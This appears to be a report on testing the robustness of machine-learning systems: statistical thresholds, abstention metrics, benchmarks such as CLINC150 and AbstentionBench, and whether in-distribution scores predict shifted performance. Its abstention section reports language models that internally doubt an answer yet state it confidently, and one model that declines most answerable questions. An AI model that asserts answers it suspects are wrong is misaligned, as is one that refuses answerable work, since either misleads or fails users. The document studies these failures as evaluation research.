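One suggestion for saving effort is to add trials only while a pass still looks feasible. But the calculation assumes that the tester fixed the number of trials in advance. If the tester instead checks after 45, 77 and 105 trials and stops as soon as the system passes, a system with a true failure rate of 5% would pass about 18% of the time instead of 10%. The tester can avoid this by fixing the number of trials or by using a statistical method designed for repeated checks.

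### Testing several conditions

A program that is slightly too fragile in all ten test conditions can still pass one of the tests by luck, so a supplier who advertises every pass will probably make a false claim sooner or later. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a false pass by the number of tests. With ten tests and a total of 5%, each test is allowed 0.5%.

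Whether the correction is necessary depends on what the hospital does with the results. If the hospital wants to say in which conditions the program is robust, it should use the correction. If it will buy the program only when the program passes in all ten conditions, it doesn't need the correction to protect against a bad purchase. A program that is too fragile in even one condition would have to pass that condition's test by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. The greater risk in this case is that a good program fails one of the ten tests by bad luck, and the correction makes that more likely.

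Combining the conditions into one score would avoid multiple tests, but it could hide a failure like the one with the oxygen mask. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, estimated how reliably a detector finds people in driving pictures for each combination of weather and light. Overall, it found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or 65.3%, with a margin of error of less than one percentage point. It found 65.0% in clear daylight, but only 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk.

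Herd and colleagues say that the foggy result would justify either restricting the detector's use or collecting more data. If the largest acceptable gap is ten points, the 22 people may already be enough to make the decision. An exact 95% interval for the foggy score runs from about 8% to 45%, and even 45% is 20 points below the score in clear daylight. The uncertainty would be greater if many of the 22 people were in the same few pictures. By contrast, the data included only one truck in fog at night, which the detector missed. The method estimates a 33% chance of detecting such a truck, but that figure comes mostly from a starting assumption of 50%.

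### Where thresholds come from

The hospital could replace the round ten-point threshold with one based on how much harm it will tolerate. Suppose its proofreaders catch nine errors in ten, and it will accept two wrong words per hundred in finished letters. The program can then make at most 20 errors per hundred words, so it must score at least 80%. A could lose 15 points and still reach this minimum, but B couldn't lose any, because it scores only 80% with German speakers.

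The amount of harm that is tolerable therefore tends to set a minimum score on unexpected inputs, so the permitted drop depends on the system's in-scope score. A fixed limit on the drop needs a separate justification, such as the risk that doctors stop proofreading.

The acceptable gap can also be based on a comparison with people or an existing system. If experienced typists get 98% of words right with German speakers and 93% with Austrians, the hospital could require the program to lose no more than five points. The typists should work from the same recordings as the program, and their scores have a margin of error too. For machine vision, researchers have derived requirements from changes to pictures that don't affect human vision, reasoning that if people can still see an object in the changed picture, the system should find it too.

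An existing system is a natural baseline if the new one will replace it, but a poor baseline leads to a lenient threshold. Another risk is that developers use their own system as the baseline. ISO says that an organisation that hasn't set a threshold at the outset must set one during development, taking a baseline evaluation into account. If the developers already know that their system loses 12 points, they may find reasons to set the threshold at 13.

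Many thresholds are simply conventions. A widely shared threshold makes systems easier to compare, but it isn't necessarily safe for a particular use. Even thresholds derived from tolerable harm usually depend partly on convention, because someone has to decide how much harm is tolerable.

### A threshold derived from aviation safety

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a requirement for a neural network from a safety target. Its example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. Pilots are still supposed to spot the signs themselves, so the safety analysis treats a missed warning as a minor failure. US aviation guidance allows minor failures a probability of up to one in 1,000 per flight hour. Pai builds on an earlier analysis that divides this allowance among the parts of the system, which leaves the sign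 detector with a limit of two missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

The detector gets 12 pictures of each sign as the aircraft approaches, and it confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six of them. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more pictures. If the network has the same chance $q$ of failing on each picture, independently of the others, the probability of missing the sign is

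$$P(\text{missed sign}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}q^i(1-q)^{12-i}$$

This stays within the limit if $q$ is at most about 12.4%. To leave a margin, Pai requires a miss rate of at most 10%. The network therefore needs a recall of only 90% on single pictures, even though the detector has to find 99.98% of signs.

Pai also calculates that a tester would need 26,393 independent pictures to have at most a one in 1,000 chance that the measured miss rate is off by more than 1.2 percentage points. He notes that this figure is pessimistic and that other methods could need fewer.

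The assumption that the network fails independently on each picture is the weak point, because consecutive pictures of a sign are very similar. A network that fails on one is likely to fail on the next. Suppose one approach in ten takes place in fog, and the network misses the sign in every foggy picture but never in clear air. Its miss rate per picture is 10%, as required, but it misses one sign in ten altogether, which is 500 times the limit.

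Pai acknowledges that the pictures aren't independent, but says he assumes independence only to set the requirements, and that testers must check the system on realistic sequences. This defence is fair only if they also test the original limit of two missed signs in 10,000, which would take about 15,000 independent approaches with no misses for 95% confidence. The requirement for single pictures is far easier to test, but meeting it isn't enough.

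He leaves robustness for future work, but suggests dividing the permitted error between robustness failures and ordinary mistakes. As the fog example shows, a network can keep its average error rate within the total allowance while failing completely in a rare condition, so the tester would also need a limit for each condition.

### Certifying an agent under disturbance

GS and colleagues designed CORE-RL for buyers of AI agents that learn by trial and error. These buyers can give an agent inputs and see its actions, but can't examine how it works. In the experiments, the agents controlled simulated robots. An attempt counted as a failure if the robot didn't complete its task or exceeded a limit on unsafe behaviour. With both conditions, an agent can't score well by giving up early to stay safe or by ignoring safety to complete the task.

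Each agent ran 10,000 times in each condition, with different amounts of noise added to its observations and movements. An agent passes in a condition if the upper limit on its failure rate is no more than 5%. The limits together have 90% confidence across nine noise settings, using the Bonferroni correction. The conditions in which an agent passes make up its operational design domain.

In one case, an agent controlling a simulated car failed in 4.60% of attempts without noise. It didn't pass only because the correction raised the upper limit on its failure rate from about 4.9% to 5.10%. The correction makes sense if the buyer wants to know all the conditions in which the agent is reliable, but it is stricter than necessary for a decision about this condition alone.

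The independence assumption is more plausible here than in Pai's example, because the simulator restarts and draws new noise for each attempt. But the guarantee covers only the simulated disturbances, and real sensors may fail in other ways. GS and colleagues say the method still needs testing in a real deployment.

They also certify the level of performance rather than the drop. An agent controlling a four-legged robot failed in 0.76% of attempts without disturbances and 3.64% with one combination of disturbances. It passed in both conditions, although it failed nearly five times as often in the second. This is fine for a buyer who can tolerate a 5% failure rate in any condition, but one who needs stable performance should also calculate an interval for the difference between the two rates.

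CORE-RL also gives a lower limit for the average reward, a score that the agent collects during an attempt. With $\bar{R}$ for the measured average and $[r_{\min}, r_{\max}]$ for the range of possible rewards, the limit is

$$\bar{R} - (r_{\max}-r_{\min})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

This requires no assumption about how rewards are distributed within the range, but the limit can be too low to be useful if the range is wide. For the four-legged robot, the average was 2,881 and the lower limit was 2,581, which is useful to the buyer. In a task where a simpler robot had to reach a goal, an agent with an average of about 26 had a lower limit of about −274. The limit was 300 below the average in both cases because the calculation used a range of about 20,000. Reducing that margin to 1 would take 900 million attempts, so finding a narrower range that the buyer can justify would be much better.

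GS and colleagues don't derive the 5% threshold from any particular harm. They also chose the limit on unsafe behaviour, setting it at 100 in the main experiments and then trying others. For the safest agent in the goal task, the average upper bound on the failure rate across nine settings with small disturbances rose from 3.3% to 47.5% when they lowered the limit on unsafe behaviour from 100 to 25.

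## Inputs the system should decline

Counting correct words doesn't measure how well the German dictation program responds to a Turkish sentence, so the tester needs a different KPI for out-of-scope inputs. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about images, states the usual rule that a system succeeds by answering answerable inputs correctly and declining unanswerable ones.

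ISO also accepts handing over to a person as a way to achieve robustness, and the tester can then measure how well the system detects inputs that should trigger a handover. This needs a separate test because a system that scores well on ordinary inputs may still miss the ones it should hand over. Corso and colleagues compared over 500 models on five properties, including accuracy on familiar data and detection of OOD inputs, and found that the five were largely independent.

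### Why one combined score isn't enough

Suppose a bank tests two chatbots on 900 queries about banking and 100 out-of-scope queries, such as requests for medical advice. Chatbot X never declines a query, while chatbot Y hands some to staff.

| Result | Chatbot X | Chatbot Y |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope, right answer | 855 | 774 |
| In-scope, wrong answer | 45 | 36 |
| In-scope, declined | 0 | 90 |
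| Out-of-scope, declined | 0 | 80 |
| Out-of-scope, answered | 100 | 20 |
| Combined score | 85.5% | 85.4% |

The chatbots are practically tied on the combined score, which counts right answers and correct declines together. But X answers 81 more banking questions correctly than Y, and it also gives more bad answers, 145 compared with 56.

The tie also depends on the mix of queries, so whoever assembles the test set could make either chatbot win. If only 5% of queries were out of scope, X would lead 90.3% to 85.7%. If 20% were, Y would lead 84.8% to 76.0%.

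Y gets 86% of the banking queries right and declines 80% of the other queries. These percentages measure different things, so the six-point difference between them isn't a drop in performance.

### Five indicators for declining

Most systems that can decline inputs score each one for how unfamiliar or uncertain it is, and decline it when the score is above a cut-off. The first two KPIs in the table describe the system at one cut-off. The other three describe it either as the cut-off changes or at a standard setting.

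| KPI | What it measures | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope recall | Share of out-of-scope inputs that the system declines | Needless declines: a system that declines everything scores 100% |
| False-decline rate | Share of in-scope inputs that the system declines | Missed out-of-scope inputs: a system that never declines scores a perfect 0% |
| AUROC (the AUC from earlier, applied to declining) | Chance that a random out-of-scope input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random in-scope one | Performance at the cut-off that people will use |
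| False-positive rate at 95% true positives | Share of out-of-scope inputs that the system accepts when the cut-off lets through 95% of in-scope ones | Performance at every other cut-off |
| Risk-coverage curve | Error rate among answered inputs (risk) against the share of inputs answered (coverage) | Whether the declined inputs were in scope |

Y has an out-of-scope recall of 80% and a false-decline rate of 10%. Each figure means little without the other, and they don't measure whether Y's answers were correct.

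Two detectors can have the same AUROC and behave very differently. Suppose the first gives 10% of out-of-scope inputs lower unfamiliarity scores than any in-scope input, but separates the rest perfectly. Its AUROC is 0.90, and when it accepts 95% of in-scope inputs, it also accepts 10% of out-of-scope ones. The second gives 10% of in-scope inputs higher scores than any out-of-scope input, and separates the rest perfectly. Its AUROC is also 0.90, but to accept 95% of in-scope inputs, it has to accept every out-of-scope one. The 95% figure doesn't show that this detector would decline every out-of-scope input if the bank could tolerate declining 10% of in-scope queries. Some researchers treat out-of-scope inputs as the positives, which changes what this KPI means, so a report should state the definition.

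Y answers 83% of all queries, and 6.7% of those answers are bad, which gives one point on a risk-coverage curve. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) gives several points from a real test. Moon gave 500 factual questions to 12 versions of small open language models and accepted an answer only if the model's estimated chance of being right, corrected using labelled answers, exceeded a cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.5, the models answered 46% of the questions on average, with 71% accuracy. At 0.75 they answered 17% with 82% accuracy, and at 0.9 they answered 4% with 89% accuracy. The last point comes from about 20 answers per model, so the low-coverage end of such a curve can be very uncertain.

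### The CLINC150 experiment

In most public data for testing chatbots before 2019, every query belonged to one of the chatbot's categories. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a data set, now known as CLINC150, that also includes queries outside the categories. Its 22,500 in-scope queries cover 150 intents, or things a user might want, such as transferring money or hearing a joke. Another 1,200 queries fit none of the intents, for example "how are my sports teams doing".

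Paid online workers wrote both kinds of query, so the two are similar in style. Only about 69% of the queries they wrote for out-of-scope prompts were actually out of scope, and the researchers had to check them carefully against all 150 intents. They reserved 1,000 out-of-scope queries and 4,500 in-scope ones for testing.

They tested seven classifiers: a support vector machine (an older statistical method), four neural networks including Google's BERT, and the chatbot platforms DialogFlow and Rasa. They also tried three ways of declining. One adds "out of scope" as a 151st category, another declines when the classifier's confidence is below a cut-off, and the third uses a separate classifier to filter queries first. These are some of the results:

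| Classifier and method | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|
| FastText, extra category | 89.0% | 9.7% |
| BERT, extra category | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| BERT, confidence cut-off | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| BERT, extra category, more out-of-scope training data | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Rasa, extra category, more out-of-scope training data | 90.9% | 66.0% |

BERT classified in-scope queries best, but its basic version answered about 60% of the queries it should have declined. Raising the number of out-of-scope training queries from 100 to 250 helped a lot, though even Rasa, which had the best recall, missed a third of out-of-scope queries.

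Larson and colleagues chose recall because an unnecessary decline only prompts the user to try again, whereas a missed out-of-scope query gets a completely wrong response. That is reasonable for a chatbot that tells jokes, but would be less so for an emergency line, where trying again delays help.

Those classifiers are now old, but *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) used the same data set to compare two newer models. One was RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, trained on the CLINC150 queries. The other was Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic that was given only the list of intents. The results are much like the bank's. Overall accuracy was 89.1% for RoBERTa and 88.5% for Claude, a difference that could be due to chance. But RoBERTa had higher in-scope accuracy (96.0% against 89.2%) and lower out-of-scope recall (58.1% against 85.6%).

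The published scores also imply false-decline rates of about 0.2% for RoBERTa and 3.5% for Claude. Not counting declines, RoBERTa answered roughly 590 of the 5,500 queries wrongly and Claude roughly 470. Claude's lead here is smaller than its lead in recall because it also confused more in-scope intents with each other.

### Whether language models decline when they should

A general-purpose language model has no fixed list of intents, so researchers test it on questions that nobody could answer properly as worded, such as how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the owner hasn't stated the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the source of that example, brings together 20 data sets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack necessary information, and others contain a false premise, depend on personal opinion or have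 no known answer.

The 20 models Kirichenko and colleagues tested had near-perfect recall on one set of questions with unknown answers and almost none on a medical set. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Training a model to reason step by step improved its answers to ordinary questions but reduced its ability to decline by 24% on average. They suspect that such training rewards definite answers too strongly. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally recognise unsolvable problems but fail to decline them.

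These scores have their own measurement error because another language model judged whether each response counted as declining, and it was right on 88% of a sample that people had labelled. If its error rate was the same for responses that declined and those that didn't, a model with a true recall of 90% would score about 80%.

Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall because precision, the share of declines that were appropriate, was generally high. Precision may be lower in everyday use, because it falls when unanswerable questions are rarer, and they made up 44.7% of a sample from the benchmark in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026).

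Most of those models are now out of date, but newer ones have similar problems. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models that plan a robot's actions from a picture and an instruction. On 6,069 such pairs, abstention rates ranged from 9.2% to 39.0%. Within OpenAI's GPT 5.4 family, size made little difference and more reasoning made the models decline less often. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also found that stronger reasoning models weren't consistently better at handling unanswerable questions.

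The most informative design is to ask each question twice, once with a right answer among the options and once without. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, did this with 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Every question included an option to abstain, and in one version they replaced the right answer with another wrong one. OpenAI's Astra had high recall, declining 74.1% of the questions with no right option, but it also declined 63.0% of the questions that had one, so removing the right answer raised its rate by only 11 points. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, rose from 0.2% to 2.1%. The average rise across eight models was about five points, and the rise was statistically clear only for Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

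Astra's declines do not appear to be random. Calculated from the published figures, Astra chose the right option about 34% of the time when it was present and a wrong one about 3%, while Sol was right about 58% of the time and wrong about 42%. When it did answer these questions, Astra was therefore right about nine times in ten, and many of its "false" declines may have been on questions it would have got wrong. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the related criticism that existing benchmarks classify questions without identifying why a particular model can't answer them. The Arctic questions also warrant some caution because language models wrote and checked them, and no Arctic scientist reviewed them.

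### Setting the trade-off

If accuracy is the only KPI, guessing never scores worse than declining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right, 75% wrong and declined 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, 26% wrong and declined 52%. By accuracy, o4-mini was slightly better, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

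The remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $c$ points. If the system has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p-(1-p)c$ on average, which is better than declining when

$$p > t = \frac{c}{1+c}$$

A penalty of 3 points therefore means answering only when the chance of being right is above 75%. With this scoring, X scores $855-145c$ and Y scores $774-56c$. Y is better when $c$ is above 0.91, which means a wrong answer does nearly as much harm as a right answer does good. At $c=3$, Y scores 606 points and X scores 420. Y also hands over 170 queries, but it stays ahead unless the staff time for each handover is worth more than about 1.1 points.

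If the bank can't agree on a penalty, it can set limits instead, such as a false-decline rate of at most 10% and an out-of-scope recall of at least 75%. Y's measured scores meet both limits. But Y declined 80 of the 100 out-of-scope queries, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 72% to 88% for recall, so the bank would need to test more of these queries to be confident that Y meets the recall limit.

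The developers must then make the system follow the chosen trade-off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the paper behind OpenAI's post, proposes stating the confidence threshold in the prompt. Moon tested this on his small models and found that they barely responded to the number. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Comparing two thresholds shows that the models weren't following the number, which a tester who saw only the 91% might miss.

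Developers can also apply a cut-off outside the model, as Moon did for the risk-coverage figures above, or change the training reward for declining to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the size of that reward directly controls the balance between accuracy and wrong answers.

### Kinds of input the developers didn't expect

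A serious objection to all these KPIs is that a detector may only catch the kinds of out-of-scope input its developers had in mind. Larson and colleagues found some evidence of this when they added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to the separate filter's training data to make up for a shortage of out-of-scope queries. BERT's recall was 40.4%, compared with 46.5% when they instead balanced the data by reducing the number of in-scope queries. Three simpler classifiers did better with the Wikipedia sentences, but none reached 40%. A likely reason is that encyclopaedia sentences look nothing like chatbot requests, so learning to reject them does little to help a filter reject out-of-scope requests.

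Cut-offs can also fail on new data. When Moon set cut-offs using one collection of trivia questions and applied them to another, the models did worse at the 75% threshold than if they had declined everything. When he swapped the collections, the cut-off was merely too cautious.

*PhantomBench* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It tests language models on invented concepts and reports that their behaviour there is a reliable proxy for their behaviour on rare real ones. But invented and rare concepts are unfamiliar in much the same way, and recall varied so much between the data sets in AbstentionBench that it would be risky to assume the result extends to questions with a false premise. Studies disagree even about the same kind of task. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) argues that large language models struggle more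 than smaller models to detect out-of-scope queries when there are many intents, whereas Claude did much better than RoBERTa with 150 intents.

The tester can measure the problem by holding back one kind of out-of-scope input, as with traffic noise for the dictation program. Suppose the bank's developers tune Y using medical and legal questions, and the tester adds questions about travel. If Y declines 80% of new medical and legal questions but only 55% of the travel questions, its recall is 25 percentage points lower on the travel questions. This is a proper performance drop because the KPI is the same on both sets.

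The opposite mistake is to decline an unfamiliar input that the system could have handled. A detector that reliably rejects Turkish may also reject a lot of Austrian German, so the tester should measure the false-decline rate on rare conditions and shifted inputs as well as on ordinary ones. Say the dictation program declines 2% of recordings from Germany and 30% of those from Austria. To check whether the extra rejections are justified, the tester can rerun the declined Austrian recordings with the detector off. If the program gets most of the words right, the detector is rejecting usable recordings because of the speakers' accent.

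## How far familiar-input scores predict unfamiliar-input scores

For some kinds of shift, there is strong evidence that models rank in the same order on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones, but their scores usually change. Suppose a hospital wants to choose a dictation program for Austrian speakers without paying to record them. If the program that does best with speakers from Germany also does best with Austrians, the hospital can choose it using the German scores alone. But it can't work out from the ranking how many of the Austrians' words the program will get right.

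### A close correlation across many models

The best-known evidence on rankings is in *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a study of more than 3,000 models, nearly all of them image classifiers. For each shift, Miller and colleagues trained a group of models on the same data and plotted shifted scores against familiar ones, as Taori and colleagues had done. They used a probit scale, which has much the same effect as the logit. These are some of the results, where R² is the share of the variation in shifted scores that a straight line accounts for:

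| Familiar inputs | Shifted inputs | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures | A rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet pictures | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos, pre-trained models | Photos from new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | Photos from new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

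On CIFAR-10, the same line related familiar-input scores to unfamiliar-input scores for neural networks and even for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar training pictures. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data only moved it along this line. The line fit wildlife models trained from scratch much less closely, leaving almost half of the variation unexplained.

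Scores can fall on unfamiliar inputs even when they form a nearly perfect line with scores on familiar inputs. Most classifiers lost 11 to 14 points on ImageNet-V2, although their ranking hardly changed. Someone who knew only the ImageNet scores could have picked one of the best classifiers for the new pictures, but would have greatly overestimated its score on them.

Developers can still use such a line to save work. If they have tested 20 versions of a dictation program on both German and Austrian speakers, and the results lie close to a line, they can estimate the next version's Austrian score from its German one. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for shifts like ImageNet-V2, the estimate would be accurate to within one percentage point for any model trained in the standard way on the familiar data alone. They also found that a trend often holds for a range of similar shifts, so scores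 on Swiss speakers might follow a line too.

A hospital comparing two suppliers can rely less on familiar-input scores, because the suppliers probably used different training data. When Miller and colleagues had ImageNet models classify CIFAR-10 pictures without any training on CIFAR-10, the models' scores followed a separate line, with smaller drops. Drawing a line for Austrian speakers also requires collecting some Austrian recordings first.

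### Why the scores line up

Miller and colleagues offer a simplified model of how a line could arise. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers and belongs to one of two equally common classes. The inputs of one class vary randomly around an average $\mu$ and those of the other around $-\mu$, with noise of size $\sigma$ in every direction. A classifier that adds up the numbers using weights $\theta$ then has an accuracy of

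$$K_{\text{in}} = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the probit is its inverse. Now let the shift multiply the signal $\mu$ by $\alpha$, multiply the noise by $\gamma$, and push the averages in a random direction. If $d$ is large, a random direction is almost certainly close to perpendicular to $\theta$, so the push barely affects the classifier. What remains is

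$$\Phi^{-1}(K_{\text{un}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(K_{\text{in}})$$

which is a straight line on probit axes. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier that scores 95% in scope would score 87.5% on shifted inputs, and one that scores 80% would score 72%. Both lose performance and keep their order.

The argument depends on the push being unrelated to what the classifier learned. An attacker who knows the classifier would choose the direction that harms its performance most, and the scores would no longer fall on a line. They can also stray from the line when the noise has a different statistical structure from the pictures. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, with no relation between neighbouring pixels, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the pictures. Plain random noise is one of the easiest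 conditions for testers to simulate, but it was among those where in-scope scores predicted least.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

A correlation across models that range from poor to excellent doesn't help much in comparing two models with nearly the same score, which is often the choice a buyer faces. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), a team based mostly at Google trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 with the same design and training data. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. The team also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier already trained on a much bigger collection of pictures, by varying only the last stage of its training.

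They tested every copy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, on severely damaged versions of those pictures, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet pictures | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
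| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies scored almost the same on ordinary pictures, but the standard deviation of ResNet-50's scores was more than 20 times as large on pixelated ones. If the pixelated scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would typically be about 11 points apart, and their scores on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict which copies would do better. Scores on ObjectNet varied much less than those on pixelated pictures. Still, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers to 51% of the ObjectNet pictures on average, compared with 25% of ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object.

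D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on in-scope inputs. They illustrate the problem with a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the daily rate at which an infected person infects others and $D$ is how many days the person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ and when $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$, so both pairs fit early case numbers equally well. But the first pair implies that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second only about 4.5%. A program that fits the early data may find either pair, depending on where its search starts.

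Underspecification, where some copies of a program fail in use and others don't, differs from a conflict between doing well on the test and doing well in use. For an example of such a conflict, doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a lesion they suspect is cancerous, and the ink appears in training photographs. Because the ink reflects the doctor's judgement, a program needs it to get the highest possible in-scope score, so every well-trained copy will tend to fail in a clinic where nobody has drawn on the patient.

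Developers can find out which problem they have by training the dictation program several times with different seeds and testing each copy on Austrian speakers. If every copy loses about 12 points, choosing another copy won't help and they probably need different training data. If the losses range from 5 to 20 points, they can keep one of the better copies and confirm its score on new recordings. A robustness result applies only to the copy that was tested, so if a supplier retrains the program, the hospital should repeat the Austrian test even if the German score hasn't changed.

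### Shortcuts and reversed rankings

The model with the better in-scope score sometimes performs worse on unfamiliar inputs. This can happen when models learn a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A program trained on these images learned to use the tube as a clue.

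Suppose 80 of 100 patients with collapsed lungs have a chest tube. A program that looks only for tubes finds 80 of the patients, while one that examines the lungs finds 75% of patients with or without a tube. The tube detector scores higher on these in-scope inputs. But among new emergency patients with collapsed lungs, who don't have tubes yet, it finds none, while the other program still finds 75%.

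If the tester instead takes the second set from another hospital where 80% of these patients have tubes, the tube detector scores higher again. The test would confirm the in-scope ranking without revealing the shortcut. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) calls such a test misspecified, meaning that it can't expose the reliance on shortcuts it is supposed to measure. Salaudeen and colleagues derived mathematically when a shift exposes this reliance, and showed that the positive trend between the two scores then disappears. Most of the leading test sets they audited still had the trend.

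Researchers had taken the correlation as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare, but on this argument it may only mean that the usual test sets leave the shortcuts intact. Those test sets can still show how much performance drops with new cameras or new regions. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that researchers prefer test sets without the correlation, which makes sense for studying shortcuts. A hospital should start from how it will use the program and ask which clues might be missing there. If all the training recordings from cardiologists have the hum of a particular machine in the background, a dictation program may have learned to associate the hum with heart terms. Austrian recordings from the same kind of department wouldn't reveal this, but recordings of a cardiologist dictating in a silent office might.

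*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports reversed rankings in several real data sets, so they are not limited to constructed examples. Teney and colleagues point out that when rankings reverse, researchers who use in-scope scores to choose which models to study further will discard the models that perform best on unexpected inputs, and so never notice the reversal.

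Wrong labels in the training data are one possible cause. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with more than 400 models trained to recognise what satellite images showed. The region of the world was a misleading clue in the training data, and the researchers also corrupted labels at random with a probability of 0.5. Among models that had memorised all the training labels, including the wrong ones, higher in-scope accuracy went with lower accuracy on the shifted images. The correlation was positive without the corrupted labels, and positive but weaker when models learned from corrupted labels without memorising them all, for instance because training stopped early.

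To memorise a wrong label, a model has to rely on irrelevant details of the image, because the relevant ones indicate the correct label. Those irrelevant details can change in a new setting. In a simpler simulation, Sanyal and colleagues found that more training data raised in-scope accuracy but lowered accuracy on shifted inputs if some labels were wrong. The satellite experiment is better evidence of how a reversal can happen than of how often reversals happen, because few developers would knowingly use labels that bad.

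### New hospitals and new patients

Some of the clearest exceptions to the trend come from medicine. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in breast tissue from several hospitals, then tested them on tissue from a hospital not in the training data. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue. Among models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. In-scope scores therefore did not predict how accurate the models would be at the new hospital or how they would rank there. The variation persisted when the researchers averaged the results for each type of model over ten training runs.

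D'Amour and colleagues found a milder version in a program that detects eye disease caused by diabetes. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random starting point for the last stage of training, and tested them on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The copies' AUC varied more on these images than on the standard test set. Part of that was expected because there were only 287 images from the new camera, against 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test that allowed for the sizes still found a difference (p = 0.007). Two copies whose confidence scores were about equally reliable on each familiar camera also differed markedly in reliability on the new one.

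D'Amour and colleagues' evidence on skin disease is weaker. Ten copies of a program that classifies skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. Chance could easily explain the extra variation for three of the four skin types they checked. For the fourth, the p-value was 0.03, which would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tests, and they call the analysis exploratory.

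Simple formulas can have the same problem. The team built 1,000 formulas for predicting eye pressure from genes, using data from mostly British people. Many genetic variants tend to occur together, so the formulas could use different variants and still perform about equally well on other British people. The formulas' performance rankings among British people and among people the study classed as non-British had a correlation of only 0.135. A researcher who picked the best formula for British people would have learned almost nothing about which to use for the other group.

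In Sharma and Tapadiva's 2026 comparison, RedDino and ResNet-50 kept the same ranking on new pictures of white blood cells, but the gap between them grew from 1.4 points to about 29, so the in-scope scores did not show how much the choice of model would matter.

Even where the trend holds at a new hospital, it may not hold for most patients there. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), MIT researchers trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows anything abnormal. They used four collections of X-rays for training and a fifth as the shifted test. Over all 71,433 images in the fifth collection, in-scope and shifted accuracy had a correlation of 0.86, much as Miller and colleagues would have expected. The researchers then searched for images on which the trend reversed, using a method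 called OODSelect, and found 55,000 (77% of the total) on which the correlation was −0.60.

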